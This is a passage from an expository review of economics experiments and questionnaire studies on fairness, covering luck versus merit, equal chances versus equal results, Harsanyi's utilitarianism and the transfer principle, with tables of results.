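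The researchers randomly assigned each spectator to one of three versions:

- **Luck.** A lottery decided who got the $6, and moving money cost nothing.
- **Merit.** The more productive worker got the $6, and moving money cost nothing.
- **Efficiency.** A lottery decided, but the worker with the $6 lost two dollars for every dollar the other gained.

The workers did not know in advance what the task would pay, so spectators had no reason to reward the better worker as an incentive to work hard. The spectators also did not know the workers' nationality.

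| Share of spectators who split the money equally | Luck | Merit | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 53.5% | 15.3% | 58.1% |
| Norway | 78.4% | 35.6% | 76.0% |

Whether the inequality came from luck or merit affected spectators' choices far more than the cost of removing it did. In the efficiency version, an equal split gave each worker $2 and destroyed a third of the money, yet spectators were about as likely to choose it as when no money was lost. Almås and colleagues measured inequality in the workers' final payments on a scale from 0 (equal payments) to 1 (one worker gets everything). Replacing luck with merit raised it by 0.195 in the United States and 0.152 in Norway. Making redistribution costly raised it by 0.011 and 0.049, and neither increase was significant at the usual threshold.

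Almås and colleagues point out that utilitarians would behave differently, treating a gap due to luck exactly like the same gap due to merit and balancing equality against waste when redistribution is costly. For example, if utility is the square root of the payment, payments of $4 and $1 give a higher total utility than $2 and $2. They also note that most experiments in which people care more about the total have used stakeholders who make many choices, whereas each of their spectators made only one. A spectator who sees only the costly version may think less about the waste than someone who can compare different costs of redistribution.

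### What random assignment hides

Behind a veil, a worker faces the same gamble in the luck and merit versions, an even chance of $6 or nothing. A cautious person who cared only about their own pay would choose an equal split in both. Yet spectators were about 40 percentage points less likely to split the money equally when the better worker had earned it than when it was assigned by luck. A veil experiment that assigns shares at random gives people no performance to reward, so it cannot measure their concern for rewarding merit, even if they choose impartially.

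Adding production to a veil experiment can make desert relevant again. Most of the groups that worked in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments chose a floor constraint, which can appeal both to someone who wants insurance and to someone who thinks good work deserves more pay.

The standard spectator experiment has the opposite weakness, because it has trouble detecting support for a floor. Spectators who wanted to guarantee each worker $1 and otherwise leave earnings alone would choose payments of $5 and $1 whatever the source of the inequality. The researchers' method would leave them unclassified, along with everyone else whose view it does not cover. Spectators dividing a few dollars for a small online job also have little reason to think about hunger or poverty, whereas Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students did think about them.

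### Egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians

Almås and colleagues used the luck and merit versions to estimate how common three views of fairness are. Egalitarians think both workers should get the same amount, whatever caused the inequality. Meritocrats accept inequality that reflects productivity but not inequality due to luck. Libertarians accept the initial earnings in either case.

No spectator saw both versions, so the researchers could not classify individuals. They worked out each share from the choices of separate groups:

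- The share of egalitarians is the share of spectators who divided equally in the merit version.
- The share of libertarians is the share who left the lucky worker with everything in the luck version.
- The share of meritocrats is the share who gave more to the better worker in the merit version, minus the share who gave more to the lucky worker in the luck version.

The subtraction removes spectators who would favour the worker with the initial earnings whether luck or productivity determined those earnings. It works if the two groups of spectators are alike, which random assignment makes likely, and if nobody rewards luck but not productivity.

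| | Egalitarian | Meritocratic | Libertarian | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15.3% | 37.5% | 29.4% | 17.8% |
| Norway | 35.6% | 42.5% | 13.8% | 8.1% |

Meritocrats were the largest group in both countries, and their share did not differ significantly between the two. Norwegians accepted less inequality because more of them were egalitarians and fewer were libertarians. Conservatives accepted more inequality than other people in both countries, but this gap was smaller than the gap between the countries. Norwegian conservatives averaged 0.322 on the inequality scale, compared with 0.399 for Americans who were not conservative.

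These spectators disagreed even though they knew what had caused the inequality and what it would cost to remove. This is evidence against the hope that impartial judges will agree once they have the relevant information.

The label "libertarian" may cover more than one attitude. Someone who leaves the lottery winner with $6 may believe that people are entitled to what they hold, or may just be unwilling to interfere with a stranger's money. Almås and colleagues acknowledge that their definition amounts to finding the existing distribution fair.

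When the cause of an inequality is uncertain, people's fairness views are harder to identify from their choices. Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden studied choices made with limited information and found that mistakes in updating beliefs may matter as much as differences in fairness views. A meritocrat who ignores evidence that a gap was earned will behave like an egalitarian, and one who forgets how often luck is responsible will behave like a libertarian. People outside the laboratory usually have limited information about what caused an inequality, so those with the same principle may support very different policies.

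### Sixty countries

The United States and Norway are both rich Western countries. To see how general their pattern is, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. They worked with the Gallup World Poll and had participants make real decisions about other people's money (Science Norway, *Which inequalities do people think are okay*). *Fairness Across the World*, which reports the results, appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026.

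On average, people around the world accepted more inequality when it came from merit than when it came from luck, and the source of inequality again mattered much more than the cost of redistribution. But views differed widely between countries, mainly on whether inequality due to luck is fair. The meritocratic view was most common in the West. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit*, a press release about the study, most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains that came from chance. In the release, Almås says that merit-based views are found mainly in democracies that are richer, more equal and more individualistic. Since these characteristics tend to go together, we cannot tell from comparing countries which of them matters, or whether the views shaped the institutions instead.

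A similar contrast appeared when researchers asked more than 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway whether to redistribute a reward between two children who had done the same task, only one of whom had been paid. *Fair or Unfair* (Urban, 2025) reports that Norwegians were far more inclined to equalize.

People also differ in what they think causes inequality in their own society. *Fairness Across the World* reports that people worldwide believe luck plays a greater role than merit. A meritocrat who believes this has a reason to support redistribution, while one who thinks most incomes are earned has a reason to oppose it. The researchers found that both fairness views and beliefs about the source of inequality help explain attitudes to policy and how much governments redistribute.

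### Advantages that somebody else earned

Much real inequality comes from neither a lottery nor a person's own work. A child who inherits a fortune did nothing to earn it, but the parents may have worked for it and may want the child to have it. A meritocrat must either take the money away and disregard the parents' effort, or leave it and reward the child for doing nothing.

Freyer and Günther (2023), in *Inherited Inequality and the Dilemma of Meritocracy*, tested how people resolve this conflict with a representative US sample of 543 spectators. Each spectator divided $10 between two people in four versions of the decision. In two versions the recipients had worked for the money themselves, and in the other two each benefited from the work of a real friend. Within each pair, the initial division depended on a random draw in one version and on the number of tasks the workers chose to complete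 in the other.

Spectators removed about 80% of the inequality between workers when luck had determined it, and about 5% when effort had. When effort determined the division but the money went to the workers' friends, spectators removed 8%, a small but significant increase. They thus treated unearned gains from a friend's effort almost exactly like earned ones. Many explained that the friends had no claim of their own, so the workers' efforts should decide the division. Spectators who thought the workers wanted their own friends to get more redistributed less.

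An experiment by Cohen and colleagues, which Freyer and Günther discuss, had the opposite result. A worker had to give all the money to one of two strangers, knowing only their favourite hobbies. Spectators redistributed between the strangers much as they did after a lottery. Freyer and Günther suggest that spectators try to respect the giver's wishes, and that a worker choosing between strangers might have preferred to split the money. This explanation would reconcile the two results, but it has not been tested directly.

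A gift of a few dollars to a friend also lacks much of what makes inheritance contentious, such as large fortunes that grow over generations and give some children better schooling. The result therefore shows only that many Americans don't object to unearned gains as such, which doesn't mean they approve of inherited wealth. Somebody behind a veil would have a selfish reason to object to such gains, since their own friend or parent might turn out to have earned little.

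Freyer and Günther classified 76% of their spectators as meritocrats, 21% as libertarians and 3% as egalitarians, based on the versions where people had worked for themselves. The meritocratic share is twice the American figure in Almås and colleagues' experiment, and differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Freyer and Günther's spectators saw luck and effort side by side, which draws attention to the difference. The initial division after effort was also proportional to the work done, whereas in the earlier experiment the less productive worker got nothing, which even someone who values merit might find harsh.

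### Whether the judge's own position matters

Spectators have no money at stake, but their own place in society may still affect what they think is fair. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) review spectator experiments in *Attitudes to inequality* and report that, within countries, richer people tend to be more meritocratic. *Value in equality* (2025), a policy brief from the International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP), instead emphasizes how similar rich and poor respondents are. It reports that in a recent experiment both groups cared most about how much effort the poor make.

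Barr, Burns and colleagues (2011), in *Individual notions of distributive justice and relative economic status*, studied distributive choice among participants who were neither spectators nor behind a veil, since they had a stake in the outcome and knew their own positions. The participants sorted coloured gravel for seven minutes, then received between £2 and £20, either according to how they ranked at the task or at random. In groups of four, each person proposed a new division of the group's £44, including their own share, and the experimenters carried out one proposal chosen at random.

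In Oxford, students and employed people matched what they gave others more closely to the recipients' starting sums when those sums were earned than when they were random. Unemployed people did not distinguish between earned and random sums. In Cape Town, the better-off made this distinction but the poor did not. This may be because people adopt the idea of fairness that suits their own prospects. However, the unemployed participants in Oxford may not have been typical, because the researchers had trouble finding enough of them and recruited many by handing out leaflets near the benefits office.

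Once a stakeholder has decided what to keep, dividing the rest among the other three people doesn't affect the stakeholder's own pay, so this part of the decision resembles a spectator's. In *The effect of education, income inequality and merit on inequality acceptance*, Barr and Miller used it to compare 626 people in Oxford, Cape Town, Bilbao and Córdoba. They were following up an American result from Almås and colleagues, in which merit increased the acceptance of inequality more among people with more education, though this result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

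Barr and Miller found a similar pattern in Oxford and Córdoba but not in Bilbao, the most equal of the four cities. Their samples were small, with 110 people in Oxford. In Oxford and Cape Town, the less educated left about as much inequality between other people when it came from luck as when it came from performance. They accepted more inequality due to luck than the better educated did, which is hard to explain as self-interest because they have had less luck themselves.

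## Equal chances versus equal results

When one of two workers had won all the money in a lottery, more than half of the American and Norwegian spectators split it equally, although both workers had had the same chance of winning. Harsanyi's veil of ignorance also gives everyone the same chance of ending up in each position, so it matters whether equal chances are enough to make a result fair.

### One ticket and two people

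Suppose Ann and Bob both want the only ticket to a concert. A third person can give it to Ann, toss a coin for it or tear it up. The choice can be fair in two senses. Ex ante fairness means that people have equal chances, or equal expected shares, before anyone knows the result. Ex post fairness means that people actually receive equal shares.

| Option | Equal chances (ex ante) | Equal results (ex post) | Somebody hears the concert |
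|---|---|---|---|
| Give the ticket to Ann | No | No | Yes |
| Toss a coin | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tear it up | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the third option gives both people equal chances and equal results, and it helps nobody. The coin toss always leaves one person with the ticket and the other with nothing, just as if the third person had chosen Ann. Anyone who thinks the toss is fairer than choosing Ann must therefore care about chances as well as results.

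### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

In the 1955 paper where he repeated his equal-chances argument, Harsanyi gave another argument for utilitarianism that needs no veil. It has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences among risky prospects meet the consistency conditions of expected utility theory.
2. Society's preferences among risky prospects meet the same conditions.
3. If every member of society is indifferent between two prospects, society is indifferent too.

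It follows that society must rank prospects by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. If everyone counts the same, the weights are equal.

Peter Diamond criticized the second premise in a short comment, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) gives a slightly adapted version of his example. One policy gives the first person a utility of 1 and the second person 0, and another policy does the reverse. A planner can adopt the first policy for certain or toss a coin between the two. The sum of expected utilities is 1 + 0 = 1 with the first policy and ½ + ½ = 1 with the coin toss, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person what he called a "fair shake".

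His objection conflicts with one consistency condition, the independence axiom. Under this axiom, someone who likes prospect X at least as much as prospect Y must also like a gamble between X and a third prospect at least as much as the same gamble with Y in place of X. For example, a person who prefers tea to coffee should prefer "tea on heads, water on tails" to "coffee on heads, water on tails", since the two offers differ only if the coin lands heads.

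Now let A mean that Ann gets the ticket and B that Bob does. A planner with no reason to favour either of them is indifferent between A and B. If we mix each with an even chance of A, independence requires the planner to be indifferent again:

½A + ½A ~ ½B + ½A

The left side is Ann getting the ticket for certain, and the right side is the coin toss. A planner who obeys the axiom cannot prefer the toss, even slightly. So anyone who agrees with Diamond about the example has to either give up independence for social choices or describe the outcomes differently.

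Harsanyi's veiled chooser is also indifferent between giving the ticket to Ann and tossing a coin for it. Someone with an even chance of being Ann or Bob has a one-half chance of the ticket if the planner gives it to Ann. If the planner tosses a coin, the chance is ½ × ½ + ½ × ½, which is also one half. The veil is already a lottery, so a second one doesn't change the chooser's odds. But the toss matters to Bob, who is not behind the veil and has no chance of getting the ticket without it.

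Harsanyi's premises also exclude a concern for equal results. Suppose one lottery gives two people a prize each on heads and nothing on tails, and another gives a prize to one of them on heads and to the other on tails. Each person has an even chance of a prize in both lotteries, so each is indifferent between them. The third premise then makes society indifferent too, even though only the first lottery gives the two people equal results. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) credits a 1981 example by Roger Myerson with showing that a premise of this kind rules out ex post egalitarianism.

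### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi argued in 1975 that people who act on behalf of others should follow, if anything, "higher standards of rationality" than in their private affairs, and in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978) he called the consistency conditions inescapable for policy decisions. The economist Amartya Sen, who had made a similar criticism to Diamond's, replied that he did not believe a higher standard of rationality meant obeying the independence axiom. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) supports Sen's view because Harsanyi's premise does not allow society to be more cautious than its members, which seems odd if society is held to a higher standard.

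Another defence of Harsanyi keeps the axiom but describes the outcomes differently. "Ann gets the ticket after a fair toss" and "Ann gets the ticket through favouritism" can count as two outcomes, and Bob may be worse off in the second because he has been treated unfairly. Preferring the toss then doesn't violate the axiom. *Fairness and risk attitudes* accepts that Diamond's example calls for care in describing outcomes, but points out that this does not settle how to redescribe them, or whether it can be done without contradiction. The axiom also forbids very little if any difference in how an outcome came about makes it a new outcome.

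Another difficulty arises after the toss. If Ann wins, the planner again has a choice between giving her the ticket and tossing for it. The planner preferred tossing the first time, so a planner who considers only what can still happen should toss again, and would keep tossing forever. The natural answer is that Bob has already had his chance, but this requires the planner to care about the past, which expected utility theory ordinarily leaves out unless the description of the outcome includes it.

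### A formula that weighs both

According to Gaudeul's *Social Preferences under Risk* (2015), the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed in 2012 that theories in which people care about how payoffs are distributed cannot be extended to risky choices just by taking expected utility, because that leaves no room for a preference for equal opportunities. An earlier model by Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005) avoided this by having people compare expected payoffs instead of actual ones. But a person who looks only at expected payoffs cannot object to a lottery on the grounds that it always ends unequally.

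Fudenberg and Levine proposed a compromise, which Kota Saito derived from basic assumptions about preferences in 2013:

U = δ × u(average payoffs) + (1 − δ) × average of u(actual payoffs)

Here u is the value of a set of payoffs, less a deduction for inequality, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on ex ante fairness. The first term is the value of the division in which everyone receives their expected payoff for certain. The second is the average value of the divisions that might actually occur.

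The ticket is a simple test case. In the original model the decision-maker receives one of the payoffs, but the formula also works for an outsider who receives neither. Suppose the ticket is worth 10 to whoever gets it, and let u be the total payoff minus 1.5 times the gap between the two people's payoffs.

- Giving it to Ann is worth 10 − 15 = −5.
- Tearing it up is worth 0.
- In a coin toss each person expects 5, so the first part of the formula is 10, while each actual result is worth −5. The value is 10δ − 5(1 − δ), or 15δ − 5.

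This outsider tosses the coin if δ is above one third and tears up the ticket if δ is below it. For any δ above zero, the outsider prefers the toss to giving the ticket straight to Ann, which violates independence.

### Giving away chances instead of money

To test whether people have this preference, Krawczyk and Le Lec (2010) and Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2013) had one person set the probabilities of two outcomes, one better for that person and the other better for a partner. A selfish expected-utility maximizer would give the partner no chance. In *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences*, Feldman and López Vargas (2023) say in one place that at least a third of participants in these studies gave the partner some chance, and in another that fewer than 30% showed a concern for ex ante fairness. The share was probably about three in ten.

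Feldman and López Vargas thought these experiments had offered too few choices to find everyone with such a taste, since a fairly selfish person might give away a small chance only when it helped the partner a great deal. They ran a larger experiment at a university in Lima, Peru, in which 158 participants each made 178 decisions. In 28 of these, the participant set the odds between two fixed outcomes, such as 85 for themselves and 5 for the partner, and the reverse.

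A person who maximizes expected utility should always choose odds of 0% or 100%, except when exactly indifferent, because each percentage point of probability changes expected utility by the same amount. About 60% of the participants chose intermediate odds in at least half of these decisions. Under a stricter test, at least 53% behaved in a way that no expected-utility maximizer would. When the partner would gain twice as much as the participant would lose, participants gave the partner's preferred outcome an average probability of 25%.

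This is good evidence that many people break the axiom, but fairness may not always be the reason. People who are unsure what they want, or who like to avoid extremes, also choose intermediate odds. Still, participants gave their partner a larger chance when the partner had more to gain, which indecision alone would not explain.

The results also conflict with the formula above. Because it values average payoffs as if they were certain, it predicts that people who put more weight on ex ante fairness will be less averse to risk, but Feldman and López Vargas found no relationship between the two. They prefer a model that compares the whole range of payoffs each person might receive, instead of the averages.

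### Winning together or winning apart

Other decisions in Lima tested whether participants cared about equal results. In 50 problems, participants divided a budget between two equally likely states, and the partner always received the same amount as they did. In another 50, with the same budgets, the partner received what the participant would have had in the other state. The participant's own risk was identical in both sets and the two people always had equal chances, but only the second set could leave them with unequal amounts.

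Participants chose the completely safe option 51% more often when the gamble could end unequally. The typical participant kept choosing it over a wide range of prices, whereas in the other version they took a little more risk whenever it paid slightly better. Very risky choices were about equally common in both versions. Feldman and López Vargas also report that 84% of individuals behaved significantly differently in the two versions, but this overstates the case, because their test checks whether a person's risk-taking in one version exactly predicts it in the other, and people who choose erratically would fail it too.

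They then estimated how each participant balanced the two concerns, using the 118 whose choices were consistent enough. The median weight was 0.21 on ex ante fairness and 0.79 on results. A third of participants gave ex ante fairness more than half the weight. Equal results mattered more to most participants, though most were also willing to share chances.

The Ugandan villagers in Clist and colleagues' experiment faced a similar comparison. When the two people in a pair would get opposite results, more villagers increased their risk than reduced it. One possible reason is that opposite results make the pair's total certain. Gaudeul expects this certainty to appeal to people who think about the pair, and expects people prone to envy to prefer winning or losing together.

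Gaudeul tested whether the way payoffs are displayed moves people between these attitudes. Participants chose between a lottery played with a partner and a sure amount. Some saw the two payoffs side by side, and others saw their own payoff as a share of the total. A significant minority still disliked lotteries with unequal results when the screen emphasised the total, so the display does not account for all of the dislike. Participants also tended to prefer a gamble to a safe but unequal division.

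### Dividing money when one person faces a risk

People with a stake may share chances out of guilt or take fewer risks out of envy. Cettolin and Riedl (2016), in *Justice under Uncertainty*, studied spectators, who had neither motive. At Maastricht University, two students together earned €16 at a task easy enough for both to get the top score, and a third student, the spectator, divided the money between them. One worker would keep exactly the amount the spectator gave them. The other's amount would be multiplied by a random number whose average was always one.

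When both workers' pay was certain, nearly all the 28 spectators in the analysis gave each worker €8. They disagreed when one worker faced a risk. A spectator who wanted equal expected earnings would still give each €8. One who wanted equal expected utility would give the worker at risk more, to compensate for the risk. One who wanted results to be as equal as possible would give that worker less, because the share could be multiplied and end up far larger than the other worker's. A utilitarian would also give that worker less, since money is worth less to a cautious person who may lose it.

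| What the worker at risk receives | Average amount spectators gave | Amount for the most equal results | Utilitarian amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the amount given | €8.39 | €8.00 | €8.00 |
| 1.5 times or half, even odds | €8.50 | €6.40 | €7.61 |
| 1.25 times (80%) or nothing | €8.13 | €7.11 | €7.11 |
| Double or nothing, even odds | €7.33 | €5.33 | €5.33 |
| Five times (20%) or nothing | €5.10 | €2.67 | €2.67 |

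(The utilitarian amount in the second row uses the average level of caution that spectators expected of recipients.)

Cettolin and Riedl matched each spectator to the view that best fitted their choices. They classified 43% as wanting equal expected earnings, 36% as utilitarians, 14% as wanting equal results and 7% as wanting equal expected utility. The first and last groups, which made up half of the spectators, judged fairness ex ante.

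The evidence for the split between utilitarians and supporters of equal results is much weaker. In the last three rows of the table, the two views lead to the same amount. If a worker receives k times the money with probability 1/k and nothing otherwise, a utilitarian and someone who wants results to be as equal as possible both give the worker 16/(k + 1), however risk-averse the worker is. Only the second row distinguishes the two views, so a single decision determined whether a spectator counted as one or the other. The finding that spectators disagree is solid, but the study provides little evidence about how many care about equal results.

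It provides evidence against Saito's model, which predicts that an inequality-averse spectator never gives the worker at risk more than €8. About three in ten did so in the second and third rows.

### Risks that people chose

Recipients in these experiments had no choice about the risk. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished brute luck, such as being hit by a meteorite, from option luck, the result of a gamble that a person could have declined. Luck egalitarians hold that society should even out inequalities due to brute luck but not those due to option luck.

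In a 2013 experiment by Cappelen and others, participants first chose between safe and risky options and then divided the pooled earnings of a pair. Tinghög, Andersson and Västfjäll (2017) report in *Are Individuals Luck Egalitarians?* that most participants were willing to redistribute from lucky to unlucky gamblers, but not between gamblers and people who had played safe. Cappelen and his co-authors called this position choice egalitarianism, because it holds people responsible for deciding to gamble but not for how the gamble turns out. Choice egalitarians are therefore more generous to unlucky gamblers than luck egalitarians, who would let both gamblers keep their results.

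Tinghög and colleagues compared the two kinds of luck with 226 people in Sweden. Some could choose between a certain 50 kronor and a coin toss for 150 or nothing, while others had to take the toss. Participants evened out the results more when the toss was compulsory. The difference was smaller when the person dividing the money had no stake in it, so self-interest was partly responsible. Tinghög and colleagues also describe a study by Möllerström and others in which spectators gave less help to victims of brute luck who had taken unrelated risks. Someone with this attitude might have less sympathy for a smoker whose illness has nothing to do with smoking.

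Bortolotti, Kölle and colleagues (2025), in *Social Risk, Fairness Types, and Redistribution*, asked whether it matters who or what makes a gamble fail. Their two studies involved 2,152 people. Online participants chose between a guaranteed 100 tokens and a gamble that paid 300 or nothing. In one version a computer decided the result. In a second the computer still decided, but a third person also benefited from the gamble. In the last version the third person decided, either sharing 600 tokens equally with the gambler or keeping them all. Spectators in a Cologne laboratory, 353 in the main study, then divided each pair's earnings.

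The researchers measured inequality within a pair as the gap between the two payments divided by their total. Before redistribution it averaged 0.83. Spectators reduced it to 0.52 in the first version, 0.48 in the second and 0.41 when another person had decided. They redistributed more often in that last version, but when they did, they did not take more from the better-off person.

An algorithm that groups people with similar choices found four main types of spectator. The table shows how each type treated three kinds of pair, and what percentage of spectators in each version were of that type.

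| Type | Both gambled: 300 and 0 | One played safe, one lost: 100 and 0 | One won, one played safe: 300 and 100 | Computer | Computer, third person benefits | Third person decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | Leave | Leave | Leave | 27.6% | 24.2% | 16.2% |
| Egalitarian | Split | Split | Split | 14.7% | 19.2% | 20.5% |
| Choice egalitarian | Split | Leave | Leave | 37.1% | 30.8% | 18.0% |
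| Insurer | Split | Split | Leave | 17.2% | 18.3% | 31.6% |

Earlier studies had not identified the Insurers, who always compensate gamblers who end up with nothing. An Insurer will take 50 tokens from someone who played safe and give them to someone who gambled and lost, but lets a winner keep 300 while a cautious partner has 100. This looks a little like support for a guaranteed floor, since Insurers act only when somebody would otherwise get nothing. But when both people gambled and one lost, an Insurer gives the loser half of the 300 tokens, which is more generous than a floor.

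Spectators helped losers about as much when the chance of success had been 25% as when it had been 75%, even though a gamble at 25% was worth only 75 tokens on average, less than the safe option, so they were not punishing people for foolish bets. Bortolotti and colleagues think Insurers became more common in the last version because spectators felt that someone had betrayed the gambler's trust. In a follow-up where gamblers knew the odds that the other person would share, Insurers made up 22% of spectators, compared with 29% in the original version, estimated by the same method. Uncertainty about the odds may therefore explain some of the increase. In both studies, spectators could not take money from the person who had kept everything, so the compensation came from an innocent partner. Some spectators might have chosen differently if they could have made that person pay.

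### What equal odds behind a veil leave open

A chooser behind Harsanyi's veil has the same chance of every position, so every society on offer is fair ex ante, even one in which a few people are destitute. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that these equal chances give no protection against extreme inequality afterwards. Maximin does limit how badly anyone can end up.

Many people do not think equal chances are enough. When a computer decided the gambles in Cologne and no third person was involved, 69% of spectators belonged to the three types that split the money between two people who had taken the same gamble at the same odds. Both people had equal chances and had accepted the risk, which is as much as a veil of ignorance can offer.

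Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments could not detect a concern for ex ante fairness. They assigned income classes at random under all four rules, so every rule gave the members of a group equal chances, and this concern gave nobody a reason to prefer one rule to another. A vote for an income floor does not reveal the concern either, since the voter may only have wanted insurance against a low income.

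The participants also took part in a real lottery. Someone who thinks a fair draw justifies its result could accept a low minimum income in the laboratory and still object to the same incomes in a society where nobody drew lots and some children were bound to be poor.

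## Questionnaire studies of distributive judgment

Experimenters can assign participants a few euros by lot, but not disabilities or national incomes. To study how people judge such cases, researchers can describe them in a questionnaire and ask what would be fair.

General surveys ask whether governments should reduce income differences, but the answers depend on what people believe about their own society. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, give an example from a study by Kuhn. East Germans wanted more redistribution than West Germans. Both groups thought the same amount of wage inequality was justified, but the East Germans believed there was more of it, so their answers didn't show that communism had made them more egalitarian.

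A short invented case avoids this problem by stating the facts. The researcher starts from an axiom, a condition that a theory of welfare imposes on every choice, and writes an example in which the axiom requires a particular answer. Respondents pick from a list of options without being told which theory favours each one. The researcher can then change one detail and give the new version to other people to see whether that detail affects the answers.

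### Grapefruit and avocados

Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On dividing justly*, asked people to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados fairly between two men, Jones and Smith. Both men want the fruit only to get as much of a certain vitamin as possible. Jones's body extracts 100 milligrams of the vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's extracts 50 milligrams from each fruit of either kind. The men cannot trade afterwards.

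Avocados are useless to Jones, so a division that wastes nothing gives them all to Smith. If Jones receives g grapefruit, he gets 100g milligrams, and Smith gets 50 × (12 − g) from the other grapefruit plus 600 from the avocados. Maximin makes the two amounts equal:

100g = 1,200 − 50g

Jones therefore gets 8 grapefruit, and each man gets 800 milligrams. The total is highest if Jones takes all 12 grapefruit, which gives him 1,200 milligrams and Smith 600. A utilitarian would choose this division if each milligram adds the same utility.

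In two other versions, Smith's body extracted only 20 or 9.1 milligrams from each fruit. Under maximin, Smith then gets more fruit to compensate. Jones is left with 4 grapefruit in the 20-milligram version, where each man gets 400 milligrams, and with 2 in the 9.1-milligram version, where each gets 200.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel also used the same numbers to describe tastes. Jones would pay up to $1.00 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados. Smith would pay up to $0.50 a pound for either fruit in one version and up to $0.20 in a second. Different people answered each question.

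| Smith's benefit from each fruit | Respondents | Equal benefit for both (maximin) | Highest total | Six of each fruit to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need: 50 mg | 163 | 82% | 2% | 8% |
| Need: 20 mg | 146 | 82% | 3% | 4% |
| Need: 9.1 mg | 52 | 38% | 12% | 17% |
| Taste: $0.50 a pound | 122 | 28% | 35% | 9% |
| Taste: $0.20 a pound | 102 | 6% | 47% | 12% |

(The remaining respondents chose other divisions.)

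When the question was about needs, most people followed maximin until it meant that Jones lost far more than Smith gained. In the third version, moving a grapefruit from Jones to Smith takes 100 milligrams from Jones and gives Smith only 9.1. Maximin was still the most popular answer to this version, but most respondents chose something else, and 27% gave each man six grapefruit and Smith all the avocados.

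In the tastes version, few people thought Smith should get more fruit because he enjoyed it less. Rawls compared people by their primary goods rather than by how satisfied they were, so this result does not count against him. It is harder to reconcile with theories that use only utilities, since the needs and tastes versions have the same utility numbers.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel also treat the 82% as evidence against utilitarianism. The case has an advantage over experiments with money because respondents are told how much each person benefits, which leaves less room for the explanation that people equalize incomes because an extra dollar does more for the poor. But respondents are not told that every milligram is equally valuable, so someone who assumed that the first 800 milligrams matter more to health than the next 400 could choose the equal division on utilitarian grounds.

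Another version is harder to explain this way. Yaari and Bar-Hillel changed the vitamins in the two fruits and what each man needed, so that the same pairs of health benefits were possible but required different divisions of fruit. Now only 37% chose equal benefits of 800 each, and 38% chose 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith, which only 2% had chosen before. This division gave Jones all the grapefruit, which Smith no longer needed, and split the avocados equally. Many respondents apparently judged how the fruit was divided as well as the health benefits.

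### Taking from the richer to give to the poorer

Most measures of inequality rely on the transfer principle, under which moving money from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality, provided the two do not swap places. Applied to welfare, the principle implies that such a transfer makes society better off.

Amiel and Cowell tested this principle in a long series of questionnaires, which they summarized in their 1999 book *Thinking about Inequality*. In one, they described an imaginary country called Alfaland and asked which of two economic programmes would make it better off. Each programme led to a different list of incomes:

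A = (1, 4, 7, 10, 13)

B = (1, 5, 6, 10, 13)

Programme B takes one unit from the third person and gives it to the second, so the transfer principle favours B. Harsanyi's chooser would also prefer B if extra income matters more to poorer people. Someone applying the stricter version of the difference principle would prefer B too, since the poorest person has the same income in both lists and the second-poorest has more in B.

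Schokkaert and Tarroux report results for 620 students in Bonn, Koblenz, Stockholm, London and Tel Aviv. Only 47% agreed with the transfer principle when it was presented as a numerical example, and 33% when it was stated in words. Few students changed their numerical answers after reading the verbal version. The verbal version may have encouraged people to reject the principle. One of its possible answers was that nobody could say which programme was better, since other people's relative positions would change too.

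The transfer narrows the gap between the second and third people but widens the gap between the poorest person and the next from 3 to 4. Schokkaert and Tarroux think many respondents disliked leaving the poorest person further behind. Nearly everyone accepted a transfer from the richest person to the poorest. These respondents did care about the worst-off, but maximin does not capture their concern because it depends only on the lowest income, not on its distance from the others.

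The same concern may explain why only about 55% agreed that society is better off when one person's income rises and nobody else's falls. Respondents mainly objected when the increase went to someone near the top.

The figures above come from questions about which society is better off. Bosmans (2006), in *Measuring economic inequality and inequality aversion*, points out that respondents also reject the principle when asked which distribution is more unequal, and that most of the evidence against it comes from questions about inequality.

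Paid experiments give similar results for the transfer principle. When students in an experiment by Traub and colleagues ranked twelve income cards, their choices followed the principle about 60% of the time. But people in paid experiments are much more willing than questionnaire respondents to accept gains that hurt nobody. In an experiment by Beckman and others in the United States, Russia, Taiwan and China, participants behind a veil voted against such gains only 10% of the time. Schokkaert and Tarroux suggest that people in a laboratory may think the aim is to earn as much money as possible.

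### Questionnaires about the veil itself

If Harsanyi is right, people should rank societies the same way whether they judge from outside or choose behind a veil. If they also care only about their own income, they should rank private gambles the same way too. Bosmans and Schokkaert (2004), in *Social Welfare, the Veil of Ignorance and Purely Individual Risk*, tested these predictions with first-year business students in Leuven, Belgium. Bosmans gives the detailed results.

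The students compared pairs of firms whose jobs paid €500, €1,500 or €2,500. One group of 93 judged which firm would offer greater social welfare to 100 new graduates. A second group of 92 imagined being one of the 100, with an equal chance of getting any of the jobs. The remaining 94 considered only their own chances of getting each job.

In five of the eight pairs, firm A paid everyone at least €1,500 and firm B paid some people €500. The table shows how many people held each job and what percentage of students chose firm A.

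| Firm A | Firm B | Outside judge | Behind the veil | Own risk only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at €1,500 | 5 at €500, 75 at €1,500, 20 at €2,500 | 37% | 26% | 27% |
| 100 at €1,500 | 20 at €500, 80 at €2,500 | 50% | 45% | 58% |
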